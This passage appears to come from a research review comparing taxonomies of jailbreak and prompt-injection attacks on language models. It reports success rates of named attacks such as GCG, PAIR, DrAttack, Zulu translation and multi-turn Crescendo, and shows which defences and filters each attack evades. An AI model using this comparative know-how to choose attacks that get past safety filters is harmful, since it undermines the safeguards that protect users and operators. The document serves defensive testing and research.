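The experts also differed in strictness. One accepted 92% of Gemini's classifications and the other 72%. In 29 of the 34 disagreements, the first accepted Gemini's class while the second wanted a more specific one. The reported accuracy of 92.0% is close to the lenient expert's rate, and could have been much lower under a stricter standard.

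Iyer and colleagues give no kappa for these verdicts of correct or incorrect, explaining that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. But the two experts' acceptance rates, 92% and 72%, are enough to calculate an upper limit. Agreement would be highest, at 80%, if the stricter expert accepted only classifications that the other also accepted. Chance agreement would be 0.92 × 0.72 + 0.08 × 0.28, or about 68%, so kappa could not exceed 0.37. Most of this disagreement was about how specific a class should be, but a taxonomy's rules need to settle that.

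Claude Opus 4.6 was the second model to reclassify the 200 attacks, using the same instructions as Gemini. It chose the same cell as Gemini for 80.5% of them but the same class for only 63.0%. Of the 39 disagreements about cells, 28 concerned only the technique, most often whether an attack was persuasion or obfuscation. This is useful evidence that goals are easier to apply than techniques. The models' agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are right, since two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

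All these checks used descriptions of attacks, not the prompts themselves. For each group, Gemini received a name and up to 800 characters of description from a paper. The descriptions usually explain how the attack works, which a tester would have to infer from an unfamiliar prompt, so agreement about actual prompts could well be lower.

### Agreement figures for the other taxonomies

Schulhoff and colleagues give the only comparable figure. They had GPT-4 classify 1,000 prompts from the contest and report about 75% agreement with their own labels. They do not give a kappa or a figure for agreement between people, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 or the definitions caused the disagreements. With about a quarter of the labels in dispute, the ranking of techniques is uncertain. The paper is also inconsistent about which technique is most common apart from simple and compound instructions, naming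 "context ignoring" in the text but "context continuation" in the chart caption.

| Taxonomy | Who or what applied the classes | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Inie and colleagues | Three people, mostly working alone | None |
| Schulhoff and colleagues | GPT-4 | About 75% with the researchers |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | The researchers | None |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | GPT-4 | None for the tactics |
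| HiddenLayer | The company's own testers | None |
| Iyer and colleagues | Mostly Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.4% by class and 86.1% by cell between two people |

The 75% and 86.1% figures can't be used to rank the two taxonomies, because one measures agreement between a model and people on real prompts, and the other measures agreement between two people on written descriptions. The taxonomies also have different numbers of categories. Almost every contest prompt contained simple or compound instructions, so agreement on those labels is easy.

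Taxonomies that allow several labels need a different calculation. Suppose one annotator labels a conversation as impersonation and goal conflict, and another labels it only as impersonation. They disagree if the whole set of labels must match, but they agree on six of the seven families if each family is counted separately. Giarrusso and colleagues could report a kappa for each family, which would show, for example, whether readers can tell goal conflict from privilege escalation. Without these figures, it is unclear whether some of the differences between families in their results come from the people who assigned the labels.

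A high kappa shows only that people can apply the rules consistently. Two annotators who sorted attacks by the first letter of each attack's name would agree almost perfectly, but the resulting classes wouldn't help anyone choose a test or a defence.

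## Whether attack classes help testing and defence

A class is useful if it helps testers or defenders predict something about a new attack beyond the features they used to classify it. Suppose a tester classifies an attack as obfuscation because the request is encoded. The label is useful if it also helps predict which filters will stop the attack or which models will comply. If the attack behaves no more like other obfuscation attacks than like randomly chosen ones, the label describes the attack but doesn't help predict its behaviour.

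When several attacks have been through the same test, a simple calculation shows how much their classes explain:

share explained = 1 − W/T.

T is the sum of the squared differences between each attack's result and the average for all attacks. W is the same sum, but uses the average for the attack's own class. The share is 1 if all attacks within each class get the same result. If n attacks were sorted into k classes at random, the share would average (k − 1)/(n − 1) rather than 0, because small groups differ by chance.

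### What benchmark coverage means

A benchmark includes only some attacks, so testers rely on classes to extend its results to attacks it leaves out. Iyer and colleagues placed six public benchmarks on their grid of four goals and six techniques.

| Benchmark | Goal | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful output | Obfuscation, persuasion, and a few instructional and cross-modal attacks |
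| InjecAgent | Hijacked tools, leaked data | Indirect injection |
| AgentDojo | Hijacked tools, leaked data | Indirect injection |
| AdvBench | Harmful output | Obfuscation |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful output | Obfuscation, persuasion |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful output | Obfuscation, persuasion |

The three main benchmarks (HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo) together cover at most six of the 24 cells. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, although Iyer and colleagues say that the three benchmarks have no cells in common.

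The six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 classes, or about 81%, which is very different from the share of cells covered. HarmBench's four cells contain 78, 108, 125 and 53 classes, the cell for indirect injection aimed at hijacking tools contains 45, and the sixth contains none.

The 25% is the share of cells in the grid, each a combination of goal and technique, that have a public test. It gives a cell with one class the same weight as a cell with 125. The 81% is the share of known classes that fall in a cell with a test. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% because the number of classes in a cell partly reflects how much researchers have studied it. That is a fair objection to the 81%, but the 25% depends on how they drew the grid. The benchmarks cover three of four categories when attacks are sorted by goal alone, and five of six when they are sorted by technique alone. Under any of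 these groupings, no benchmark tests service disruption or attacks on model internals, and this gap is more informative than either percentage.

Neither figure is the share of attacks that anyone has tested. HarmBench has 18 attack methods, and its four cells contain 364 classes. Even if each method belonged to a different class, HarmBench would directly test only 5% of the classes. Counting the other 95% as covered assumes that attacks in the same cell behave alike.

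The gaps also differ in what is needed to fill them. To cover attacks on model internals, testers could reuse the requests in standard tests, but they would have to add the attacks and get the access these require. For example, Iyer and colleagues cite an attack that suppresses the tokens a model uses to refuse, which succeeded on 96% of AdvBench requests, compared with 69% for GCG.

Service disruption needs new measurements, because all six benchmarks score the content of the answer. Iyer and colleagues show how to design a test for one cell that the benchmarks leave empty, service disruption by instructional techniques, which has 13 classes and 37 distinct attacks from 25 papers. The test would record cost and delay as well as correctness, as they recommend for attacks like OverThink, so here a tester can tell from the goal what to measure. But attacks in the cell still have different effects,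 since OverThink leaves the answers correct while CatAttack triples the error rate.

### Success rates by class

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of whether similar attacks get similar results. It evaluates 17 jailbreaks on nine models, using ten questions from each of 16 categories of forbidden content, and classifies the attacks by how the attacker produces the prompt.

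Only five of the models, all fairly small and open-weight, were tested against every attack. The last column gives the range of average success rates on those five.

| Class | How the attacker produces the prompt | Attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-based | Copies a popular one from the internet | AIM and two "developer mode" prompts | 35–41% |
| Obfuscation-based | Encodes, translates or breaks up the request | Base64, Combination, Zulu, DrAttack | 6–52% |
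| Heuristic-based | Mutates or searches from a starting prompt | AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, LAA | 53–85% |
| Feedback-based | Revises it using gradients or scores | GCG, COLD-Attack, PAIR, TAP | 45–57% |
| Fine-tuning-based | Trains a model to write it | MasterKey, AdvPrompter | 34–39% |
| Generation-parameter-based | Keeps the question and changes how the model samples its reply | Generation Exploitation | 68% |

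On these five models, the classes explain 73% of the variation in how often attacks work, compared with 31% for random classes. An attack's success rate is therefore quite strongly related to how the attacker produces the prompt.

Two-thirds of the remaining variation comes from the obfuscation class. DrAttack, which splits a request into pieces and replaces words with harmless-looking synonyms, succeeded 52% of the time, while the other three attacks in the class succeeded 6% to 13% of the time. Hong and colleagues place DrAttack in a separate class for decomposition, apart from encodings and translations. Their grouping fits these results better, although they did not design it to predict success rates.

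The obfuscation class is also a poor guide to how well an attack will work on a different model. Requests translated into Zulu succeeded at most 21% of the time on the five small models but 79% on GPT-3.5 and 76% on GPT-4. Chu and colleagues suggest that only the more capable models can read Zulu and encoded text. DrAttack, which is in the same class but uses English, worked fairly well on every model.

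Some of the difference between classes may come from how many chances each attack had. The human-written prompts are fixed, so each question got one attempt per prompt. Attacks that use another language model could revise a prompt up to 50 times, and GCG and COLD-Attack had 500 steps of search. Generation Exploitation produced 50 responses to each question and counted as successful if any was harmful. If the responses were independent and every question equally easy, a 2.3% success rate per response would be enough to reach 68%.

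The models also answered many of the questions without any attack. The baseline success rate across the nine models was 42%, ranging by category from 3% for illegal activities to 94% for "AI usage disclosure". Under the formal definition of a jailbreak in the opening section, questions that a model already answers should not count.

In six of the 16 categories, attacks succeeded less often on average than plain questions. For political activities, plain questions succeeded 86% of the time and attacks averaged 70%. Chu and colleagues suggest that models with strong safety training recognise the jailbreak text itself and refuse because of it. On Llama 3.1, the three human-written jailbreak prompts had a 0% success rate, compared with 39% for the plain questions.

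The kind of harm can also change which attack works best. LAA, which starts from a prompt template and searches for a suffix, had the highest success rate overall. On Llama 3.1 it succeeded on every question about political activities, but on questions about terrorism it did worse than the Zulu attack, which succeeded on 40% of them. LAA's prompts always contain the original question, so a model may detect particular English phrases in it. A tester who tried one attack per class on one subject would miss this variation between subjects.

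### Defences against the same attacks

Chu and colleagues then added eight defences, including a perplexity filter and Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that screens prompts. The table gives the range of success rates within each class, with and without some of these defences. The rates are averages over nine models, or five for attacks that need white-box access. Generation Exploitation is missing from these results.

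| Class | No defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-based | 43–62% | 43–62% | 0% | 0% |
| Obfuscation-based | 16–63% | 4–63% | 16–57% | 2–36% |
| Heuristic-based | 58–87% | 58–87% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Feedback-based | 45–65% | 9–65% | 12–59% | 2–19% |
| Fine-tuning-based | 34–56% | 34–56% | 0–29% | 0–4% |

Two of the classes predict Prompt-Guard's effect very well. Prompt-Guard stopped nearly all the human-based and heuristic-based attacks, including LAA, which was the most successful attack without a defence. The other classes are much less predictive. In the fine-tuning class, MasterKey's success rate fell from 56% to 0%, while AdvPrompter's fell only from 34% to 29%.

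Whether an attack starts from an existing jailbreak prompt predicts these results better than its class does. Chu and colleagues record this property for each attack and call the existing prompt a "seed". The three heuristic attacks and MasterKey start from a seed, and the three human-based attacks are themselves existing prompts. Prompt-Guard reduced the success rates of these seven attacks to 1% or less, while the nine attacks without a seed still succeeded 12% to 59% of the time.

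Prompt-Guard cut GCG's success rate from 57% to 12%, but the other eight attacks without a seed each lost at most about 15% of their original success rate.

Chu and colleagues conclude that researchers should give heuristic attacks lower priority because these attacks are easy to stop. This seems too broad. Prompt-Guard may have learned to recognise the seeds, which are variations on a few well-known prompts. A heuristic search that started from an unfamiliar prompt might do much better. LAA also remains highly effective against many models that have no such filter.

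The perplexity filter divides the attacks differently again. It reduced Zulu from 30% to 4% and GCG from 57% to 9%, and left the rest unchanged. Zulu and GCG are in different classes, while Base64, which the filter didn't affect, is in the same class as Zulu. Hong and colleagues separate encodings from translations at a lower level of their taxonomy, so their subclasses would distinguish Base64 from Zulu.

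No taxonomy is best in every case. Hong and colleagues put PAIR and GPTFuzzer in one class because both use a language model to write prompts, but with Prompt-Guard in place, PAIR still succeeded 56% of the time and GPTFuzzer only 1%. Chu and colleagues put the two in different classes. Iyer and colleagues put PAIR in the same cell as human-written jailbreaks, under persuasion, yet Prompt-Guard reduced the success rate of AIM, a human-written jailbreak, from 62% to 0%. A tester who tried only PAIR would therefore misjudge how well Prompt-Guard protects against attacks in this cell, even though HarmBench covers the cell.

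### A second test of defences

Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks against five defences on two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measure a defence by

defence success rate = (α − α_d) / α,

where α is the attack's success rate without the defence and α_d its rate with it. A defence that reduces an attack from 40% to 10% therefore scores 75%.

Three of their seven classes had only one attack in the test, so the results can't show whether members of those classes behave alike. The table covers the other four. The first column of results gives the range of average attack success rates across ten undefended models, and the other two columns give the ranges of defence success rates on the two small models. Llama Guard is a language model from Meta that checks prompts for unsafe content, and Hidden State Guard looks for signs of an attack in the target model's internal activity.

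| Class | Attacks | ASR | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | Best-of-N, FlipAttack | 18–42% | 95–100% | 100% |
| LLM | PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo | 40–50% | 0–31% | 96–100% |
| Strategy | ReNeLLM, DrAttack, CodeAttacker, PAP | 26–67% | 27–96% | 99–100% |
| Flaw | MultiJail, CipherChat | 27–30% | 22–90% | 20–100% |

The shuffle and LLM classes help predict which attacks Llama Guard will stop. It stopped nearly all shuffle attacks but few LLM attacks, which are written by another language model. But each class has only two attacks, so this is weak evidence of how Llama Guard would handle a new attack in either class.

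Knowing that an attack belongs to the strategy class is almost no help in predicting whether Llama Guard will stop it. Llama Guard stopped at least 93% of successful attacks by CodeAttacker, which presents a request as computer code, but only 33% to 36% of those by PAP, which uses persuasion. PAP looks more like PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which also produce natural, persuasive text. If these three were grouped together, the share stopped would range from 0% to 36%, a much narrower range than for the strategy class. However, it is easy to find a grouping that fits once the results are known, so this one would need testing on other attacks.

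The two attacks in the flaw class had similar average success rates across the ten models but very different rates on some individual models. MultiJail, which translates requests into other languages, averaged 30%, and CipherChat averaged 27%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, MultiJail succeeded 68.5% of the time and CipherChat 9.5%, while on Claude 3.7 Sonnet the rates were 17% and 42.5%. Hidden State Guard stopped every CipherChat attack but only 20% to 49% of the successful MultiJail attacks, so a defender who tested only CipherChat would seriously misjudge the class as a whole.

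Hidden State Guard also shows that a defender sometimes doesn't need classes. It stopped at least 96% of the otherwise successful attempts for 11 of the 13 attacks, which covered five complete classes and part of a sixth. The exceptions were MultiJail and ActorBreaker, which builds up over several turns. For the other 11, knowing an attack's class would barely help predict whether the defence stops it.

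How well a defence works can depend more on the model than on the attack class. SelfReminder, which adds safety instructions to the system prompt, stopped all of Best-of-N's and DrAttack's successes on Llama, but on Mistral it stopped only 1% of Best-of-N's and none of DrAttack's. The Llama figures rest on few successes, because both attacks rarely worked on the undefended model. However, PAIR succeeded 37% of the time on undefended Llama and shows a similar gap, with SelfReminder stopping 78% of its successes on Llama and 15% on Mistral.

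Xu and colleagues also measure how evenly an attack's success is spread over different models:

concentration = Σ (αᵢ / Σ αⱼ)².

Here αᵢ is the success rate on model i, and the inner sum covers all the models. With ten models, the value ranges from 0.10, for an attack that works equally well on all of them, to 1, for an attack that works on only one.

They conclude that strategy-based and multi-round attacks generalise best. The results for CodeAttacker, a strategy-based attack, support this, with a concentration of 0.11 and an average success rate of 55%. But DrAttack, also strategy-based, has a concentration of 0.15 and a success rate of 26%. They tested only one multi-round attack, ActorBreaker.

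### What happens inside the model

If the attacks in a class work for the same reason, they may have similar effects inside the model. At each layer of processing, a language model represents a prompt as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Xu and colleagues compared the hidden states of successful and failed prompts from each attack, using

μ = distance( average state of successes, average state of failures ).

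A large μ at a given layer means that the model represents successful and failed prompts differently at that layer. For most attacks, the difference was greatest in the last layers. Best-of-N, PAIR and CipherChat produced sharp changes near the output, while MultiJail and GPTFuzzer produced a gradual change from the middle layers onwards.

These patterns don't follow the classes. Best-of-N, PAIR and CipherChat share a pattern despite belonging to three different classes, and CipherChat and MultiJail differ even though they belong to the same class. That difference could help explain why Hidden State Guard reliably caught CipherChat but not MultiJail. However, GPTFuzzer produced the same gradual change as MultiJail, and the guard stopped at least 99% of its successful attacks, so a gradual change does not in itself make an attack hard to detect.

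When Xu and colleagues plotted the hidden states of successful attack prompts in an early layer, each attack method formed its own cluster. In a deep layer, all the jailbreaks lay in one region and the harmless prompts in another. Neither result supports the attack classes, because the clusters did not match them in either layer.

The clusters may also come from shared wording. Attacks that use the same method often share a template, so an early layer could separate them by their common words alone. The templates might also explain part of the separation in the deep layer. A researcher could check this by putting harmless requests into the same templates. If the hidden states of these requests fell among those of the jailbreaks, they would reflect the form of the prompt rather than its harm.

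A stronger test of the classes would leave one attack out of a detector's training data. A researcher could train a detector on a model's hidden states for prompts from CipherChat and other attacks, but not MultiJail, and see whether it detected MultiJail. If training on other attacks from MultiJail's class helped more than training on the same number of prompts from other classes, the class would be useful for detection. The test would also work for detectors that read only the prompt. Hong and colleagues have released a suitable dataset, with 445,752 jailbreak examples labelled by source and tactic and over a million harmless prompts.

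### Unstable success rates

All these comparisons depend on success rates that vary from study to study. Two studies, one by Chu and colleagues and one by Xu and colleagues, tested four of the same attacks on three of the same models. Each cell of the table gives Chu's figure first and Xu's second.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 88% / 97% | 100% / 95% | 100% / 99% |
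| GPTFuzzer | 31% / 23% | 85% / 92.5% | 79% / 88.5% |
| PAIR | 46% / 37% | 62% / 67.5% | 92% / 54% |
| DrAttack | 35% / 15.5% | 80% / 26.5% | 74% / 49.5% |

The two studies' results for LAA and GPTFuzzer are fairly close, but their success rates for DrAttack on GPT-3.5 Turbo differ by over 50 percentage points. That is more than the gap between most of the classes in either study. The studies used different requests and judges, and Chu and colleagues' requests were easier, since GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 44% of them without an attack.

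Automated judges can also bias comparisons between classes. Xu and colleagues compared success rates based on automated judges with those based on human labels. The rates differed by 0.34 percentage points for the best judge, which combines several language model agents, by 8.33 for Llama Guard and by 11.66 for a simple yes-or-no prompt. Common errors included relying on superficial signs of agreement and misjudging harmful content in a fictional setting. The first error could distort results for attacks that seek an affirmative opening, and the second could distort results for role-play.

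Agreement on individual responses is a better check of a judge's accuracy than a small difference in success rates, because a judge's errors can cancel out. A judge that wrongly accepts ten responses and wrongly rejects ten others gets exactly the right success rate. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, an earlier version of the *JailbreakRadar* study, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three people label 640 responses. Their GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority label on 94.84% of them. An error rate of about 5% is small compared with the largest differences between classes, unless the errors are concentrated in one class.

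Success also varies when an attacker repeats the same attack. Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts for each of 12 requests and report a stability score, β, for each attack. They define β as the standard deviation of success rates across requests, but most of their figures match the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no results for a single request:

β = √( p(1 − p) ),

where p is the share of the ten prompts that succeeded. Three successes in ten give 0.46, and so do seven. An attack that always fails gets a perfect score of 0, so a low β doesn't mean that an attack is reliable.

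The scores vary almost as much within the strategy class as across all 13 attacks. CodeAttacker averaged 0.06 and ReNeLLM 0.44, while the averages for all 13 ranged from 0.03 to 0.44. ReNeLLM's β was above 0 for all 12 requests, so the attack sometimes worked and sometimes failed on each one.

Chance variation matters most for detailed comparisons. If a tester tries an attack as unstable as ReNeLLM once on each of 160 questions, chance alone gives the success rate a standard error of about 0.44/√160, or 3.5 percentage points. For a single category of ten questions, the standard error is 0.44/√10, or 14 points. A study may therefore have enough data to compare attacks overall but not for each kind of harm.

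Success rates also go out of date. In Xu and colleagues' tests, LAA succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% on the other four, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini. Neither study tested a model released after 2025. Developers can train a new model to resist a well-known attack without making it resist the rest of the class, so a class that predicted success on older models may not predict it on newer ones.

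## Attacks that taxonomies fail to separate

To pick one attack from each class, testers have to know which class each attack belongs to. The table classifies the seven examples from the opening section by technique under four published schemes. A dagger (†) marks labels inferred from a scheme's definitions. The researchers gave the other labels themselves, either to the attack named in the first column or to attacks of that kind.

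| Example | Rao and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense suffix (GCG) | Lexical | Logprobe | Obfuscation, automatic attack | Obfuscation |
| Fluent prompt (Liu's AutoDAN, PAIR) | Pragmatic† | Logprobe (AutoDAN), LLM (PAIR) | Genetic algorithm (AutoDAN), LLM refinement (PAIR) | Obfuscation (AutoDAN), persuasion (PAIR) |
| Role-play request (DAN) | Pragmatic | Strategy | Impersonation and fiction, goal conflict | Persuasion |
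| Encoded request | Orthographic | Flaw | Obfuscation | Obfuscation |
| Typing errors | Orthographic† | None† | Obfuscation† | Obfuscation† |
| Irrelevant sentence (CatAttack) | Lexical† | None† | Cognitive overload† | Instructional |
| Planted instruction | Semantic† | None† | Obfuscation†, goal conflict† | Indirect injection |

Xu and colleagues cover only attempts to obtain harmful content, so they have no class for the last three examples. Rao and colleagues classify distractors (unrelated requests added to a prompt) as lexical, so the irrelevant sentence is probably lexical too. Giarrusso and colleagues put instructions hidden in uploaded files under obfuscation and orders to ignore earlier instructions under goal conflict, so a planted instruction could fall under both.

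Most of the differences between columns are harmless. GCG's suffix is lexical in one scheme and logprobe in another because the first sorts attacks by features of the text and the second by how the attacker searched for it. The more serious problems occur within a single column, where one attack sometimes has several labels, as GCG's suffix does in the scheme of Giarrusso and colleagues, and very different attacks sometimes share a label. In the scheme of Iyer and colleagues, four of the seven examples can count as obfuscation: an unreadable suffix, AutoDAN's readable prompt, a cipher and a few typing errors.

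Attacks that share a label can also get very different results. Xu and colleagues class both ReNeLLM and DrAttack as strategy-based. ReNeLLM disguises a harmful request as a harmless task, and DrAttack splits the request into pieces. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReNeLLM succeeded 79.5% of the time and DrAttack 2.5%. On Qwen2.5-Max, the rates were 0% for ReNeLLM and 49% for DrAttack. Neither attack is consistently stronger, so a tester who tried only one would badly misjudge one of the models.

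### Search methods and finished prompts

Iyer and colleagues list GCG and the suffix it finds as separate attacks, but the catalogue they gave Gemini to classify attacks has a sample entry that gives "universal adversarial suffix" as another name for GCG. Gemini therefore had a reason to classify the suffix as GCG. This kind of confusion could affect much of the data, because about 40% of the classified mentions are of search methods.

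Iyer and colleagues also don't consistently follow their stated rule of classifying a search method by the prompt it produces. Liu's AutoDAN evolves readable prompts from handwritten jailbreaks, so by this rule it should probably be under persuasion, with PAIR and the handwritten jailbreaks. They instead put it under obfuscation, in a group of ten "gradient/evolutionary methods", a label that describes how AutoDAN searches.

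A single search method can produce more than one kind of prompt. Iyer and colleagues note that an attack made with GCG might be an obfuscation attack, a jailbreak or a prompt injection, yet their grid lists GCG only once, as obfuscation aimed at harmful output. If an attacker used GCG to write an instruction and planted it in a web page, a tester who relied on that entry might try a filter on user messages, which the planted text never passes through.

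The same confusion makes a result hard to interpret in the student exercise run by Giarrusso and colleagues. Triggers found by optimisation can count either as lexical techniques, which belong to the obfuscation family, or as automatic attacks. Students used only lexical techniques in 41 conversations, 12 of which succeeded. Automatic attacks also had 12 successes. Giarrusso and colleagues don't explain how far the two groups overlap.

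The overlap matters because the whole obfuscation family had only 13 successes in 139 conversations. If these include the 12 lexical successes, lexical techniques worked 29% of the time and the rest of the family worked 1% of the time. If the researchers counted the 12 only as automatic attacks, all 13 successes came from other conversations, and obfuscation without triggers worked much more than 1% of the time. A defender would draw opposite conclusions about ciphers and misspellings in each case.

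### Combined attacks

An attacker can plant an instruction in a web page and write it as a jailbreak. Such an attack has to get past two defences, so

P(success) = P(model follows the planted text) × P(model produces the content, given that it follows the text).

If the model follows planted text 60% of the time and, when it does, produces the prohibited content 30% of the time, the attack succeeds 18% of the time. Halving either probability would halve the success rate. A tester can't take the second probability from an ordinary jailbreak test, because a model may refuse a request on a web page more or less often than the same request from a user.

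Iyer and colleagues found no public benchmark that tests this combination. Another combination on their list is an image that contains a written request for the system prompt. The image gets past filters that read only text, but the attack works only if the model also gives the words in the image more authority than they should have. This combination's cell in their grid is also empty, like the one for the planted jailbreak.

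Giarrusso and colleagues recorded 2,347 labels for the 1,254 conversations in which students used some technique, an average of 1.9 per conversation. These labels cover the seven families and automatic attacks. If they had allowed only one label per conversation, they would have lost 1,093 labels, or 47%.

Some combinations may also be more effective than their parts. DAN prompts, which combine fiction with goal conflict, succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations (32%), compared with 15% for the impersonation and fiction family and 12% for the goal conflict family. This is weak evidence that the combination caused the difference, because there were only 22 conversations and the tasks were not equally difficult, but neither family's rate would have been a good estimate of DAN's.

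Recording only the family of an attack can also hide the fact that it combined techniques. The most successful pair of techniques in the exercise, which worked in 6 of 20 conversations, was prefix injection with objective juxtaposition (setting a legitimate aim beside a harmful one). Both belong to the goal-conflict family, so a record of families alone would show only one label.

### Attacks spread over several messages

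Crescendo is a multi-turn jailbreak. The attacker starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden content, building on the model's replies. In the last message, the attacker may just ask the model to expand on what it has just written.

Most classes in these schemes describe a prompt, but in such an attack there may be no single adversarial prompt to classify. Suppose a filter gives text a score s for how adversarial it looks and blocks anything that scores c or more. If the attacker's messages are m₁ to mₙ and the replies are r₁, r₂ and so on, the attack can satisfy

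s(mₜ) < c for every message, but s(m₁, r₁, m₂, r₂, …, mₙ) ≥ c.

When an attack is spread across several messages that each look harmless, a filter that reads one message at a time would pass all of them, while one that reads the whole conversation could detect the attack. Annotators who labelled each message separately might also record only harmless questions.

The published schemes classify Crescendo by different properties. Xu and colleagues put it in their multi-round class, which describes how an attack is delivered. Iyer and colleagues cite it in a group of deceptive and psychological techniques that also includes role-play. The closest class in Giarrusso and colleagues' scheme is "incremental poisoning", which describes the effect of the early messages on the context. Rao and colleagues' scheme has no class for a sequence of messages, although it could be used to classify the individual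 messages.

The number of turns does seem to matter. In the student exercise, incremental poisoning used alone succeeded in 12 of 36 conversations (33%), compared with 14% of all conversations. In the defence tests by Xu and colleagues, Hidden State Guard stopped nearly all the otherwise successful attempts for most single-turn attacks, but only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama for ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack.

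Xu and colleagues suggest that multi-turn attacks work because safety training uses mostly short, single-turn exchanges. Another possibility is that defences check too little of the conversation at once. These problems would need different fixes, but the "multi-round" label covers both. The label also doesn't show what the messages contain, since an attacker can spread a role-play, an argument or a cipher over five turns. It would therefore be better for researchers to record the number of turns alongside the technique than to treat "multi-round" as a separate technique.

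### Overfull classes

Some classes contain too many different attacks to be informative. Iyer and colleagues found examples for 401 classes, and 60 of these contain ten or more distinct techniques. The largest, for small changes to images, contains 126. The class for GCG has 67, and the class for prompts that a language model repeatedly refines has 57. Six of the 60 account for 361 attacks, or 15% of all those classified.

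An overfull class isn't a problem if its attacks behave alike, but Iyer and colleagues didn't test whether they do. They recommend splitting the largest classes. The new classes would stay in the same cells, so, as they point out, splitting wouldn't change their estimate of how many cells the benchmarks cover. But that estimate doesn't count the 125 attacks left untested when a tester tries only one from the image class.

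Iyer and colleagues propose splitting the image class into gradient-based attacks, diffusion, adversarial patches and typography, but this split also needs more work. "Gradient-based" describes how an attacker finds the changes, while "patch" and "typography" describe what ends up in the image. An attack that uses gradients to design a patch would fit two of the new classes. The split would make the class smaller but would introduce the same confusion between method and product that affects GCG.

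Four of the six classes singled out as overfull are defined by a search method, such as evolutionary search or reinforcement learning. This is probably because one search method can produce many kinds of prompt, so a class based on the method tends to collect attacks that have little else in common.

### Names that don't match attacks

Researchers also have trouble telling which attack a paper is about. GCG appears under 29 different names in 376 papers, or 44% of the papers in which Iyer and colleagues found any attack. AutoDAN appears under 11 names in 259 papers.

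Merging attacks with similar names can cause a different error, because two attacks can share a name. A program that merged them this way would treat Zhu's AutoDAN and Liu's as one attack. Iyer and colleagues checked 76 doubtful claims that an attack was new and found 16 cases in which different methods had ended up under one name, as well as five attacks that researchers had rediscovered without crediting the original.

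Citations don't always show where an attack originated. Iyer and colleagues checked 100 of the sources their software had recorded for attacks. They confirmed 72, found 14 wrong, and classed 14 as ambiguous because the attack had no clear originator. Many of the wrong citations credited the first academic paper on a technique that users had invented informally.

The same class name can also mean different things to different researchers. HiddenLayer points out that people use "prompt injection" for a way of delivering text, a technique, a model's behaviour, an attacker's objective or the resulting damage.

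### Empty cells and misplaced attacks

Five of the 24 cells in the grid by Iyer and colleagues contain no classes. They say two are empty because an attack there would have to get past two defences at once, and they describe the other three as gaps in the literature. One of these three covers the use of images, audio or video to disrupt a service, but their appendix mentions published attacks of this kind, in which altered video makes a model produce more than 200 times as many tokens. They acknowledge that these attacks ended up in neighbouring cells.

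The way they assigned attacks makes such mistakes likely. They placed classes in the grid, then had Gemini match each attack to the single closest class, so no attack could land in a cell that contained no class. Gemini could answer that no class fitted, but they told it to pick the closest class if any captured how the attack worked. Classes for altered video and for excessive output would each have captured half of an attack that combined the two. The empty cell therefore reflects their list of classes more than the literature.

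A cell that contains some attacks can still omit others that belong there. OverThink's puzzle reaches the model through a web page or other outside source, which matches the definition of indirect injection. The grid has a cell for indirect injection aimed at disrupting a service, and it contains four classes, but Iyer and colleagues list OverThink under instructional techniques instead. A tester who checked that cell for ways a web page could run up an operator's costs would not find the best-documented example.

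### The argument against single labels

These cases suggest a general argument that no taxonomy can work if it gives each attack only one label:

1. Attacks have several properties that can vary independently, such as technique, goal, channel, number of turns and search method.
2. Attackers can combine these properties freely, and can also use several techniques at once.
3. A single label records only one property.
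4. Any single-label taxonomy will therefore put some clearly different attacks in the same class.

Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) combined 912 ways of disguising a request with 125 harmful requests to produce 114,000 prompts. They labelled each prompt with one of 14 kinds of cyberattack, such as phishing or malware. The label comes from the original request, so all 912 versions of a request have the same label, and it doesn't distinguish one disguise from another.

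But properties that can vary independently don't always do so in practice. In the classification by Iyer and colleagues, 95% of obfuscation classes and 89% of persuasion classes aim at harmful output, and 45 of the 49 classes of indirect injection aim at hijacking tools. Someone who knows the technique can usually guess the goal, so a single label may convey more than it would if technique and goal were unrelated. The pattern may partly reflect what researchers have chosen to study.

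The second premise is also mostly right, though some combinations make no sense. A search that needs the model's gradients, for example, requires white-box access or a substitute model. Hossain and colleagues produced every pairing of disguise and request, but that doesn't show that every pairing works, and many may be poor attacks.

The third premise is the weakest, because one label can stand for a combination of properties. Each cell in the grid by Iyer and colleagues, for example, stands for both a goal and a technique. In principle, a taxonomy could have a class for every combination, which would give each attack a single label without losing information.

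The difficulty is the number of classes. Five axes with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A label from only one axis would not distinguish among the 4⁴ = 256 combinations that share it. The total of 1,024 assumes that each attack has exactly one value on each axis. If an attack can have more than one, each axis has 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible sets of values, and the total is 15⁵ = 759,375. Iyer and colleagues classified 2,360 attacks, so nearly all of these classes would be empty.

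A single-label taxonomy of practical size therefore can't separate all attacks that differ in important ways, but it may still work for a narrower purpose. For example, an operator deciding which sources of text an assistant may obey mainly needs to know the channel an attack comes through, so a role-play and a cipher from the same web page can share a label.

### Three replies

One option is to classify each attack by its dominant mechanism, as Xu and colleagues do. This is quick, and the class counts add up to the number of attacks. But to identify the dominant mechanism properly, a tester would have to remove each part of the attack in turn and measure how much the success rate fell.

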